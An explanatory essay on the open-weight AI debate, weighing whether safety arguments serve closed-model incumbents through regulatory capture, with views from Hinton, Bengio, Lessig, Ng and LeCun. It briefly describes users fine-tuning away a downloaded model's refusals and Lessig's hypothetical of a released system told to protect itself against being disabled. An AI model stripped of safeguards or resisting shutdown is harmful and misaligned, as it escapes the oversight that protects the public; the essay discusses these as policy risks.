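# Advocates of caution about open-weight AI who have no commercial stake

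## Open weights and the charge that safety arguments protect incumbents

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Meta's Llama models and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, are well-known examples. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about whether developers should publish the most capable models this way. Those who urge restraint worry mostly about misuse. Their critics reply that talk of danger benefits the companies that sell access to closed models, because rules against open weights would remove their cheapest competitors. The critics call this regulatory capture, which means that firms bend the public rules that govern them towards their own interests. But many of the people urging restraint work for no AI company, which is awkward for the critics.

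### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts until the model turns an input, such as a question, into a useful output. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific review to which more than 30 countries and international bodies nominated advisers, describes several levels of access to AI models. At the more restricted levels, users reach a model only through its owner's service, either in an app, as with the image generator Midjourney, or by sending requests from their own software, as with Anthropic's Claude. OpenAI lets customers fine-tune GPT-5, which means training it further on their own examples, but GPT-5 still counts as closed because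 OpenAI keeps the weights. A model is open-weight when the public can download its weights. Strictly, an "open source" model also comes with its training code and data, under a licence with few conditions. Llama does not meet that definition, but people on both sides of the dispute use the two terms loosely.

Requests to a closed model run on computers its owner controls, so the owner can log or filter them, close a user's account, or correct the model for everyone at once. A downloaded model runs without the developer's knowledge. Even if the developer trained it to refuse dangerous requests, a user can fine-tune the refusals away or delete the code that filters its answers. Bengio and colleagues grant that most users have neither the skill nor the wish to do this, but they worry about the highly motivated few. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) add in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management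 Framework* that the largest open models need so much computing power and expertise that the danger at the frontier lies mainly with well-resourced actors. That is somewhat reassuring, but less so once such an actor has removed a model's safeguards and distributed the result.

Developers cannot recall a model's weights once they have released them. Sites that host models, such as GitHub and Hugging Face, can take a file down, which stops casual users, but anyone who already has a copy can keep it or post it elsewhere. The developer also cannot make anyone install a corrected version. Tse and colleagues point out that a company can open a closed model later but can never reverse an open release. Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, wrote their framework jointly with Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open models itself. This account of the control a developer loses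 by releasing weights therefore does not come only from firms with a closed product to sell.

Open weights let a small team adapt a model to a minority language, a hospital keep patient records on its own machines, and safety researchers study a model's internal workings, which closed services seldom let them do. Bengio and colleagues say that these benefits may outweigh the added risk for models too weak to be dangerous. They also estimate that the best open models are less than a year behind the best closed ones, so the best open models may not stay weak enough to be safe.

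### Marginal risk

Much of the argument is about marginal risk, which Bengio and colleagues define as the extent to which a release "counterfactually increases" risk beyond what existing models or other technologies already pose. "Counterfactually" here means compared with a world without the release. If a would-be poisoner can get the same instructions from a library or a model that is already public, a new release adds little risk, however alarming its answers look. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recorded a high-level consensus in favour of this measure, and the report's wording allows for a release that lowers a risk.

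The yardstick is hard to apply because the result depends heavily on what the new model is compared with. Suppose a new open model is exactly as capable as a closed one already on sale. Judged by capability alone, the open model adds no risk. But it may add a good deal if the closed model's owner refuses dangerous requests and bans the people who make them.

The baseline also moves, because each release becomes one of the "existing models" against which people judge the next. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up to a large one even when each step looks acceptable. For example, if ten releases each raised a risk by 5 per cent, together they would raise it by about 63 per cent.

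### The quarrel of October 2023

The best-known version of the charge that safety arguments protect incumbents came in the days before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain and teaches at Stanford, published a letter titled *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm* in his newsletter, The Batch, on 25 October. He wrote that some lobbyists for large companies were trying to persuade governments to require licences for large AI models, and that some of those companies would prefer not to compete with open source. A few days later he told the *Australian Financial Review* more bluntly that large technology companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction", and that this fear had become "a weapon for lobbyists". Business Insider repeated the remarks.

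Ng's letter accepts that many worried people are sincere, but it lists others besides companies who have money to gain: individuals who collect speaking fees, legislators who attract campaign contributions, and nonprofits that raise funds "to combat the phantoms that they've conjured". In November, *Keep Open Source Free!* (Ng, 2023) again accused "some nonprofits and individuals" of exaggeration, alongside the companies. Showing that an advocate has never worked for an AI company therefore does not fully answer Ng. A year later, in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, he conceded that the motives behind any one person's actions are hard to guess, and said he would rather argue about policies.

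Yann LeCun joined in on 29 October. He was then Meta's chief AI scientist and a professor at New York University, as he had told a US Senate committee the month before (LeCun, 2023, *Testimony of Yann LeCun*). He was replying to Max Tegmark, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, though people often conflate his post with Ng's remarks. In the exchange, which DailyAI reproduced, LeCun accused Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of "massive corporate lobbying" and of attempting "regulatory capture of the AI industry". But he told Tegmark, "You, Geoff, and Yoshua are giving ammunition" to people who were lobbying for a ban on open AI research and development.

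"Geoff" is Geoffrey Hinton and "Yoshua" is Yoshua Bengio, with whom LeCun had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. According to The Decoder, LeCun said that most academics support open research, named Hinton, Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell as exceptions, and said that their fear-mongering gave the lobbyists material. In a post on 31 October, quoted in Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023), LeCun told Hinton that he and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" those who wanted to protect their business by banning open models.

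The word "inadvertently" matters because LeCun separated company heads who seek capture from scientists who help them without meaning to. He also didn't judge all the company heads alike. In a Hugging Face collection of his posts from that autumn, he grants that Hassabis, "at least, is sincere", though he also praises Meta as one large company "not lying about AI existential risk", which suggests that the others were. NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over 'fearmongering' claim* reports that Hassabis denied his company wanted regulatory capture. Hinton replied to Ng that he had left Google to speak freely about the danger.

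LeCun's position invites the same suspicion, because Meta had released Llama's weights and the rules he opposed would have hampered its plans. The Decoder suggested that Meta might want its models to become something like Google's Android, a free base on which it could sell services. The same article added that a researcher of LeCun's standing could choose his employer, and so presumably believed what he said. That seems fair, and the same reasoning has to apply to Hinton. LeCun has since left Meta and now chairs his own company, AMI Labs (LeCun and Manyika, 2026, *Learning Abstractions*). His view has not changed. At a Paris trade fair in 2026, he said that those restricting access to models "want to keep control", TechCentral.ie reported.

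Other firms with an interest in openness made the charge too. Chris Padilla, who led government affairs at IBM, a longtime backer of open-source software, called raising fears about open-source innovation "a classic regulatory capture approach" in a story Fortune (2023) carried that December. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) named David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, among those still making the charge in July 2026, when dozens of technology companies signed a letter backing open weights.

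The 2023 quarrel was mostly about human extinction, which is only part of the case against open weights. LeCun complained at the time that Tegmark treated the two questions as separate, but they are partly separate. Tse and colleagues cover misuse and accidents in their framework but leave out loss of control, because they find no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does. A reader could agree with Ng that extinction is far-fetched and still worry about a poisoner using a model stripped of its safeguards. LeCun's reply to that worry was not about lobbying. He wrote that a chatbot might save such a person a little time over a search engine, but the hard laboratory work would remain. This is an argument about marginal risk, and it should be judged on evidence about laboratory work, regardless of who makes it.

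### Four claims inside one charge

"Regulatory capture" covers at least four separate claims in this dispute, and some can be true while others are false.

The origin claim is that AI companies devised the safety arguments. Ng's remark that companies were "creating fear" is an example, if "creating" is taken literally. Publication dates can settle much of this, since an argument published before the companies had anything to sell cannot have begun as their sales pitch.

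Ng makes a claim about motive when he writes that nonprofits conjure up phantoms to raise money. Such a claim may be true of one person and false of a colleague. Financial records help test it, but they cannot prove that someone is sincere, and a sincere person's argument can still be wrong.

Another version of the charge concerns why some arguments get heard and others do not. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, made it most plainly in the 2023 dispute. She called belief in extinction risk a "quasi-religious ideology" that Big Tech was using to shore up its position, Business Insider reported. If ten honest scientists have ten different worries, and companies pay lobbyists to repeat only the one that suits them, then company money decides which worry reaches the minister, even though no scientist has lied.

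The outcome claim is about who gains from the resulting rules, and it can be true even if everyone acts in good faith. Aswin Prabhakar, an analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued in LinuxInsider's *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI* that large firms can absorb the cost of strict regulation while small ones cannot, which leaves a "moat" around the large firms. He thought lawmakers could avoid much of this by writing exceptions for open models, so the size of the gain depends on how the rules are drafted. A rule that benefits incumbents is not necessarily a bad rule. Casey Newton made a similar point during the Bletchley summit in Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation*, arguing that some safety rules are simply about safety.

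The pure-capture explanation is that the safety case against open weights exists only because it serves incumbents, the companies that already lead the market, here mainly those selling access to closed frontier models. On this view, company interest explains the arguments, who makes them, the attention they get and the rules that follow. Few critics say this outright. Ala Shaabana, co-founder of the Opentensor Foundation, which promotes open AI, came close when he told LinuxInsider that the extinction warnings of Big Tech's AI leaders were "all PR". Hinton took Ng to be alleging a "big-tech conspiracy", which is a stronger claim than the one Ng had written.

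The journalist Garrison Lovely challenged the conspiracy version of the charge in The Obsolete Newsletter in December 2024. He reasoned that if fear of extinction served Big Tech, the heads of the largest technology companies should be spreading it. He found that most of them, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jeff Bezos of Amazon, played the danger down, and that Elon Musk was the only current leader of such a firm to say explicitly that AI threatens human existence. This is evidence against an industry-wide plot, but weaker evidence against LeCun's charge, which was aimed at the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Executives at all three had warned of extinction.

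Independent advocates are a more direct test of the charge. They are people who argue for restraint and have no known commercial stake that restraint would serve. A commercial stake here means any pay, shares, investment or other income that depends on how well an AI company does. The main groups are academic computer scientists such as Bengio, Hinton and Russell, biosecurity researchers at universities and research institutes, and the staff of nonprofits such as Tegmark's. Whether a particular advocate qualifies depends on the facts of each case, because Hinton worked at Google until 2023, nonprofits rely on outside funding, and professors can own shares.

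## Theory: what support from people without a stake can show about capture

Economists, lawyers and political scientists have studied regulatory capture for decades, mostly in railways, airlines and banking. Their work is useful here because people arguing over open weights tend to accept or reject the capture charge as a single claim. Support from an advocate with no commercial stake is good evidence against some parts of that charge and almost no evidence against others.

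### What a diagnosis of capture requires

Two Harvard scholars, Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, argue that people diagnose capture far too easily. On their definition, an industry captures regulation when it sets out to turn the rules to its own benefit and against the public's, and manages this consistently or time after time. Someone who alleges capture therefore has to do three things:

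- say what the public interest is, in terms that evidence or argument could overturn;
- show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted;
- show that the industry sought this move, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

A firm that gains from a rule has not necessarily captured it, because almost any rule makes someone richer. Motive does not prove capture either. Carpenter and Moss compare it to a son's bitter quarrel with his father days before the father's murder, which would give the police reason to investigate the son but would not be enough to convict him. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that created the new railway commission, because he expected the commission to come round to the railways' view. Scholars have quoted his letter ever since as proof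 of capture, but Carpenter and Moss reply that it proves only what one interested man expected to happen.

The charges of 2023 call for the same caution. When Andrew Ng wrote that company lobbyists wanted governments to license large AI models, he was describing intent and action. He left open the harder questions of whether licences would harm the public and whether governments were moving towards them because companies had asked. Independent advocates are relevant to both questions. A university scientist who argues that releasing a model endangers people is disputing the critic's account of the public interest. Her advice is also another possible cause of the policy, since a minister who followed it might have done the same without any lobbying.

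Capture can also work by weakening rules, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. They suspect that firms unite more easily behind a demand for fewer rules, which cuts costs for all of them, than behind a barrier that helps some firms and hurts others. So a company that publishes open weights and lobbies against restrictions could be guilty of capture too. In principle, a nonprofit or any other advocate without a commercial stake could be as well, because Carpenter and Moss allow that activists may bend a rule toward their own preferences if, for example, they value safety more than the public does.

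They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Capture is strong when the public would be better off with no rule or a completely new one. It is weak when industry influence reduces the rule's benefit but the rule still does more good than harm. Closed-model companies could therefore shape a rule on open weights to their advantage, and the rule could still make the public safer.

This is a demanding standard, and Carpenter and Moss admit that it may miss real cases. They think the old Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the American airline business, comes closest to meeting it, but even there they find it hard to prove what the industry caused. A critic of AI companies could fairly object that hardly any accusation would pass. A charge of capture that fails the test is unproven but may still be true.

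### Influence without payment

Money is the most obvious way to sway someone, but not the only one. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, a chapter of the same book, asks why American bank regulators so often sided with the banks in the two decades before the crash of 2007–2009. Self-interest explains some of it, since many officials later took jobs in finance. But Kwak thinks many of them were genuinely persuaded that free financial markets served the public. He uses the term "cultural capture" for the influences that made them easier to persuade. Officials tend to trust people they see as part of their own group, to adopt the views of people with higher status, and to side with people in their social circle.

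Some of Kwak's evidence comes from psychology experiments. People sorted into groups on trivial grounds gave more money to members of their own group. In another study, people labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz received better offers in a bargaining game, even though the label was in effect assigned at random. Kwak also describes a visit by staff from a new consumer protection bureau to a large bank in 2010. A bank executive mistook an official of the agency that regulated the bank for one of the visitors and introduced himself. The official replied, "No, I'm one of you."

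Kwak wrote about regulators, but he notes that academics can be captured too. He expects the effect to be strongest where the issues are technically complex, the industry has high status, and the two sides know each other socially. All of that is true of AI, where professors and company researchers have often studied or worked together. A computer scientist who owns no shares and takes no fees could still have absorbed the outlook of friends at a closed-model company. *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023) suggests that popular scientists may also sway policymakers through their visibility, and treats this as a possible new form of capture that nobody has yet studied in much detail. If so, it would apply to both Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton.

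Cultural capture can explain almost anything, which weakens it as a theory. Kwak accepts that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that it decided the outcome. In *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* (2013), he recalled that the hard part of writing about it was distinguishing it from "plain old ideology". He still conceded the difficulty in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), because regulators' decisions always have more causes than are needed to explain them. Carpenter and Moss insist that a change in the intellectual climate counts as capture only if it harms the public and firms deliberately set out to produce it.

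If a critic can cite a paid advocate as evidence of ordinary capture and an unpaid one as evidence of cultural capture, no advocate can count as evidence against the charge. To be testable, the idea of cultural capture has to predict something about particular people, for instance that an advocate's views shifted after she grew close to a company, or that she sides with the company on other questions too. It is hard to attribute an advocate's views to the social influence of closed-model companies if she keeps demanding rules they oppose.

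### Bootleggers and Baptists

In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle, an economist who was then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, described how sincere campaigners and profiteers come to support the same rule. His example was the law, common in parts of America, that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for it because they thought drinking on a Sunday was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked it because it shut their legal competitors for a day. The two groups did not need to conspire or even meet. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle went further and claimed that social regulation lasts only when both groups want it. The Baptists supply a moral case that politicians can repeat in public, and the bootleggers supply money. The bootleggers can also rely on the Baptists to see that the law is obeyed.

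One of his later examples is closer to a modern policy dispute. In the early 1990s, court decisions and new regulations closed millions of acres of federal forest in the Pacific Northwest to loggers, to protect the northern spotted owl. Environmentalists had campaigned for this. Timber became scarcer and its price soared, which helped Weyerhaeuser because it owned forests. The company had to restrict logging on 320,000 acres, but its profits for one quarter were 81 per cent higher than a year earlier. Checking whether the environmentalists owned timber shares would not have shown whether Weyerhaeuser gained.

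Yandle's model requires sincere people with no stake, so finding them among those who urge restraint on open weights cannot count against it. Closed-model companies may still amplify the scientists whose worries suit them, and may still profit from the rules that follow. LeCun more or less described Yandle's model, without naming it, when he said that Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were "inadvertently helping" the companies. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) similarly warns that lawmakers who respond to understandable fears about AI may unintentionally expose the public to capture. But the model does not support the pure-capture explanation, because the Baptists would have objected to Sunday drinking even if no bootlegger had profited from it.

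The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the model to AI in a 2023 essay for his firm, a16z. He thinks the bootleggers usually win, because they are cynical and the Baptists are naive. He adds that anyone who draws a salary or grants "to foster AI panic" is probably a bootlegger too. This is a harsher form of Ng's complaint about nonprofits, and it stretches the word "bootlegger" a long way. Whether someone has a financial reason to keep to a position depends on whether her income would stop if she changed her mind. A professor whose university would pay her the same whatever she said about open weights has no such reason. The staff of a nonprofit that raises money by warning about AI may have one, though it is not a commercial stake in an AI company.

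The Baptists-and-bootleggers model also fits support for deregulation. Many academics defend open models out of a sincere belief in open science, and some companies would make money if governments left those models alone.

Yandle offers a way to tell the two groups apart by reading the details of the rule. Bootleggers wanted to stop legal sales on Sundays, but they would not have supported a ban on Sunday drinking, because they would have lost customers. The Baptists might have welcomed such a ban. In AI, someone worried about misuse should want strict duties on any dangerous model, open or closed. A company that only wanted to get rid of cheap competitors would prefer duties that it already meets and open developers cannot.

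### How companies influence AI policy

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews from January and February 2024 to identify the channels of influence AI companies use. The interviewees were current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, mostly in the United States. The researchers contacted nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. The interviewer showed each expert a table of possible channels, asked for additions, and asked which channels mattered most. Two authors then coded the transcripts independently.

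Agenda-setting, which means steering what policymakers take the problem to be, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence over academics in 10, the management of information in 9, and the media and status in 7 each. So there is some support for Kwak's idea in AI policy, and one expert spoke of politicians wanting to be near "the cool tech CEO". But none of the interviewees suggested that regulators identify with the AI industry as bank regulators did with banks. The counts show which channels a small, non-random group of experts recognised on a list, and do not measure how much any channel changed a law.

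The most relevant remark came from a former congressional staffer, who said that companies can back people whose sincere "ideological commitments" already match their own, and need not pay anyone to change their view. Wei and colleagues mention advisory board seats, endowed professorships and university partnerships as ways to back such people. The staffer's point is exactly the amplification claim, and the strategy works because the people companies support are sincere.

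The interviews give less support, though, to what critics of AI safety say about the direction of capture. Most interviewees feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted that it was happening. One said that companies had not yet made their products profitable, which was a stronger reason in early 2024 than it is now. The other thought that regulatory barriers hardly matter to competitors when training a model costs a billion dollars. Interviewees also described industry efforts to widen the open-source exemption in the European Union's AI Act, and said that companies resist regulation partly by praising open source as an engine of growth. Most did not think that anyone had captured American AI policy so far. Wei and colleagues also warn that some corporate figures who allege capture,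 including Andreessen and LeCun, seem to be serving their own interests.

Companies have more people making their case. According to figures that Wei and colleagues collected, industry hired 85 per cent of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023. One interviewee said companies accounted for 77 per cent of the registered meetings on AI that senior members of the European Commission held that year.

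Companies have less of an advantage in written evidence. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied 2,664 public comments on 40 American proposals and requests for information about AI. At equal length, comments from universities and civil society groups contained more than twice as many citations as those from businesses, the opposite of what we would expect if companies were swamping officials with technical material. Tran and colleagues found little sign that companies capture regulators through public comments alone. Their measure is rough, because an official may pay more attention to a large company's letter with few sources than to a professor's letter with many, and it leaves out private meetings.

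### How far a witness should change a reader's mind

An example with invented numbers shows why independent advocates are evidence against one part of the charge but not another.

Suppose a reader gives a 50 per cent chance to the pure-capture explanation and a 50 per cent chance to the explanation that concern about open weights is at least partly sincere, whatever use companies make of it. Then an expert with no known commercial stake publicly supports restraint. Suppose this was four times as likely if the concern is partly sincere (an 80 per cent chance) as under pure capture (a 20 per cent chance).

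A simple example has 100 possible worlds, 50 with sincere concern and 50 with pure capture. The expert speaks up in 40 of the sincere worlds and 10 of the pure-capture worlds. Pure capture therefore accounts for 10 of the 50 worlds in which she speaks up, so hearing her lowers its probability from 50 to 20 per cent. The probability does not fall to zero because she may have a stake that nobody knows about, or may have picked up her opinion from a company without noticing.

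Three witnesses with no connection to one another reduce the probability of pure capture much more than one does, to about 1.5 per cent, because each multiplies the odds against it by four and even odds become 64 to 1. But if two of the three only repeat the first, they add nothing, and the probability stays at 20 per cent. Real advocates fall somewhere between, because they read the same papers, sign the same letters and sometimes share funders. If, once the reader had heard the first witness, the support of the second and third were each only one and a half times as likely under sincere concern as under pure capture, the probability of pure capture would be 10 per cent.

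The starting probability of pure capture is debatable. Metcalf (2025), in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, argues that AI safety rules have enormous potential for capture. A reader who therefore started at 90 per cent for pure capture would still be at 69 per cent after one witness, and at about 12 per cent after three unconnected ones. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives a reason to start lower. Although it is sceptical of central regulation, it observes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep competitors out in recent decades.

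How the experts were chosen matters more. The four-to-one ratio applies only to an expert the reader picked before knowing her opinion. There are thousands of AI researchers, so a campaigner could find three to endorse almost anything. The calculation must therefore also include independent experts who favour open weights.

The same exercise gives a very different answer for the amplification claim, that company money largely decides which worries reach policymakers. An unpaid scientist who worries about open weights is about equally likely to exist whether or not the claim is true, since companies can only amplify a worry that somebody has. If such a scientist is 1.1 times as likely when the claim is false, one such witness lowers the claim's probability from 50 per cent to 48, and three unconnected ones lower it to 43. At a ratio of exactly one, even a thousand witnesses would not change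 it. The ratio might fall below one for famous advocates, because if company money helps decide who gets heard, an advocate's fame is weak evidence of its influence.

Lobbying records would be better evidence on amplification, as would a comparison between scientists whose worries suit the companies and equally qualified scientists whose worries do not. Testing the outcome claim requires reading the rules and working out who gains from them.

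### Arguments and the people who make them

All of this concerns why people make the safety case. A reader could put the probability of pure capture at 1.5 per cent and still think that open weights add no risk worth regulating, because sincere people are often mistaken. Judging a claim true or false by its origin is the genetic fallacy, which people in this dispute commit in both directions.

Whether people stand to gain from restrictions on open weights doesn't settle whether the danger is real. Closed-model companies would profit from restrictions, but that doesn't make the danger imaginary, as a familiar argument claims, just as Weyerhaeuser's profits were not evidence of whether the spotted owl needed the forest. It also doesn't follow that the danger must be real because Hinton left Google and has nothing to gain. Many of the bank regulators Kwak describes seem to have believed in deregulation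 without being paid to, and looking back, he thinks they were catastrophically wrong.

A person's stake matters when others have to take her word for something. Most readers cannot judge for themselves whether a model would help a novice grow a dangerous virus. If they rely on an expert's opinion, they can reasonably ask whether she would say the same thing if it were false, and a large shareholding makes it more likely that she would. Once she publishes an experiment, they depend on her word much less, because other researchers can check the method and repeat the experiment.

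## Statements and surveys: what independent advocates argue and who agrees

The best-known independent advocates differ in their reasons for restraint. Geoffrey Hinton bases his case on what criminals can afford, while Yoshua Bengio is more concerned with who should decide whether to release a model's weights. This counts a little against the pure-capture explanation, because people repeating an industry's talking points would probably give more similar reasons.

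### Hinton on the cost of training

In a talk at Ai4, a conference in Las Vegas, in August 2024, Hinton called the open release of large models "crazy" (Buntz, *The Godfather of AI weighs in on engineering controls for superintelligent AI*, 2024). He argued that few criminal gangs can afford to train a large language model, but that they could fine-tune released weights for cyberattacks.

The argument is that most bad actors who want a powerful model cannot afford to train one. If a company publishes its model's weights, they get the trained model for free and can fine-tune it for a small fraction of the training cost. Because the expense of training was what kept them out, the argument goes, governments should stop companies from publishing large models.

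Hinton had made the same point that February at a conference of Toronto's Vector Institute, where he said that publishing large models was like letting people buy nuclear weapons at Radio Shack, a chain of electronics shops. Balakrishnan and McIntyre (2024) report in *AI can't be slowed down, Hinton says* that he also told the audience nobody could now slow AI down, which was why he had not signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause. He wanted regulators to focus on closing off large models instead. That combination would suit a closed-model company, which could keep training its models while competitors stopped releasing free ones.

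The first step is the weakest. Even when someone else has paid for training, running the largest open models takes costly hardware and expertise. Governments can pay for training anyway, so the argument barely applies to hostile states. The third step holds better for removing a model's refusals, which fine-tuning can do cheaply, than for teaching it a skill it lacks, which takes good data and expertise.

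Hinton returned to Ai4 in August 2026 and shared a stage with Andrew Ng and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Ng repeated his 2023 charge that leading AI companies spread fear to "drive laws that crack down on open-weight models". Hinton conceded that money and fearmongering play a part in the debate, but he said all industries would rather escape regulation and compared AI companies with tobacco companies. He did not want Elon Musk or Mark Zuckerberg deciding how governments regulate AI. These remarks suggest that he has not absorbed the AI industry's outlook.

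He also replied to people who expect defenders to win because they have more resources. According to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”拉响警报* (2026), a Chinese news report on the conference, he said defenders have to stop every attack because an attacker needs to succeed only once. He was talking about AI attacks in general, but the point is relevant to open weights, whose supporters often say that defenders can use the same models. If a company stops 99 per cent of attempts to break in, for example, the chance that at least one of 200 attempts succeeds is about 87 per cent.

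The arithmetic can also favour the defender. Many attacks need several steps to all go right, and the defender has to block only one. If an attack has five steps and each works half the time, it succeeds about 3 per cent of the time. Hinton's rule is most worrying where a single success does enormous harm, as with a virus that spreads by itself, and less so where a break-in costs one company money.

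### Bengio on who should decide

Bengio has worried about access to powerful models since 2023. In written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee that July, he named access (who can use powerful AI systems, how many people, and under what duties) as one of four things governments could influence. A year later, in a post titled *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he granted that open release had done a great deal of good, but he expected the balance to change as models became more capable. He wanted the public, through its governments, to decide when that point had come, rather than leave the decision to company executives alone.

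He argues, roughly, that some future model will be dangerous enough that publishing it could harm people everywhere, and that nobody could reverse the release. Many of the people at risk will never deal with the company, and the company has its own reasons to publish or not. He concludes that the decision should belong to somebody who answers to the people bearing the risk. The argument applies equally to a closed company that wants to deploy a dangerous model on its own servers, and it gives such a company no special right to judge its competitors.

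By December 2025, Bengio was describing three kinds of catastrophe in *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*: chaos caused by weak actors, the concentration of power among strong ones, and loss of control to the AI systems themselves. Open weights put dangerous abilities within reach of more people, which raises the first risk, but they also make it harder for a few companies or governments to keep those abilities to themselves, which lowers the second. He proposes managing advanced AI as a global public good, which would mean neither leaving it to a few companies nor giving it to everyone.

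Yoshua Bengio seems to take the concentration of power seriously. In early 2026, at the launch of the second *International AI Safety Report*, he complained that the media paid too little attention to companies using AI to create monopolies and politicians using it against their opponents, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio: 'The ball is in policymakers' hands'*. In October he published an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), urging researchers at the leading companies, many of whom he had trained or influenced, to quit. Closed-model companies compete fiercely for these researchers, so it would be strange for an ally of those companies to ask them to leave.

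In the letter, Bengio also admitted that he had long played down his colleagues' warnings because he loved his work and did not want to believe it could do harm. He called this motivated reasoning. Scientists can evidently mislead themselves for years without a financial motive, and this could also happen to those who are too pessimistic.

His position is difficult to put into practice because no single public decides. Hedlin (2026) observes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open models, including DeepSeek's and Alibaba's, now come from China. Voters in Canada or France can restrain developers at home, but people there will still be able to download what a company in Hangzhou publishes. Bengio's proposal therefore depends on an international agreement. He thinks countries will see that such an agreement is in their interest, as they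 did with nuclear weapons.

### Lessig, Seger and the example of open-source software

Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, told the newsletter Transformer in 2024 that publishing weights amounts to giving away a bomb without "any way to defuse it necessarily". He had more reason than most to defend open AI, because he founded Creative Commons, which provides free licences for sharing creative work, and sat on the boards of the Free Software Foundation and the Electronic Frontier Foundation.

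Lessig did not think the models of that year posed much danger. He explained in Transformer's *Lawrence Lessig is very worried about freely available AI model weights* that he was troubled because computer scientists did not know how to control the more capable ones to come. He imagined somebody releasing a system instructed to protect itself against anyone who tried to disable it. Defenders of open weights often point to Linux, the free operating system whose public code lets thousands of programmers find and fix its flaws. Lessig admires Linux but thought the comparison "obviously fallacious", because nobody had tried to prevent nuclear war by giving every country a bomb.

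He also said that "maybe you wouldn't worry" if chips could shut down a dangerous model, users could not remove safeguards, and there were better methods of control. He accepted that open models may be the only kind people in poorer countries can afford.

Lessig's change of mind is better evidence than a lifelong sceptic's opinion would be, because it went against positions he was famous for. He was also representing a group of OpenAI whistleblowers at the time, so he was not close to that company. But he is a lawyer and had to rely on computer scientists for his view of the technology. If those included Hinton and Bengio, he is partly repeating them and is not a wholly separate source.

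In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Elizabeth Seger of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research nonprofit, and more than twenty co-authors gave a fuller account of why software may be a poor guide. When someone finds a flaw in open-source software, programmers can usually write and distribute a fix, so publicity tends to help defenders. A model that can help someone make a pathogen exposes flaws outside the model, such as laboratories that sell DNA without checking the customer, and these can take years to repair.

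Seger and her co-authors then asked whether developers could provide each benefit of openness in another way. They could give outside researchers deep access under supervision, reward people who report flaws, and let the public influence how they govern their models. The paper concluded that some models might soon be too dangerous to publish, at least at first, and that developers should assess the risks before deciding. It did not oppose open release in general.

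The weak point in Seger's argument is her alternatives to open release, which leave companies in control of access. A researcher who works under a company's supervision needs its permission, and can lose it by publishing something embarrassing. She wouldn't need permission if she had a copy of the weights on her own machine. This criticism doesn't depend on suspecting Seger of serving companies.

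### Testing the nuclear comparison

Hinton and Lessig both make comparisons to nuclear weapons, but Li drew a different lesson from nuclear history at Ai4 in 2026. She said that physicists publish most of their science freely while governments tightly control materials such as uranium, and she wanted people to stop talking as if AI had to be either open or closed. Li is not independent in this dispute, since she runs an AI company, World Labs, as The Current's *AI pioneers are split on the technology's risk to jobs* mentions, but her point does not depend on who makes it.

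How Li's comparison applies to AI depends on what corresponds to uranium. The nearest equivalent is probably the computing power needed to train a model. But weights are the product of that computing power, which is why Hinton considers publishing them so dangerous. Li's comparison supports controlling some things and sharing others, but it does not settle whether a set of weights should be controlled or shared.

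Comparing open models to nuclear bombs has bigger problems. A model that finds a hole in a hospital's network can also help the hospital close it, whereas a bomb has little use except as a weapon and does not shield a city from someone else's bomb. The effects of a bomb are also well known, while people still have to measure how much a given model adds to what a criminal could already do. Lessig himself judged that the open models of 2024 were not yet comparable to bombs.

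Events in cybersecurity have since provided a rough test. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a closed model with exceptional hacking ability. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, said that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of it. A few months later the Chinese open model GLM-5.3 reached a similar level. More than a month after its release, Nathan Lambert, who has worked on open models at the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, found little sign of catastrophe and wrote that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had been open.

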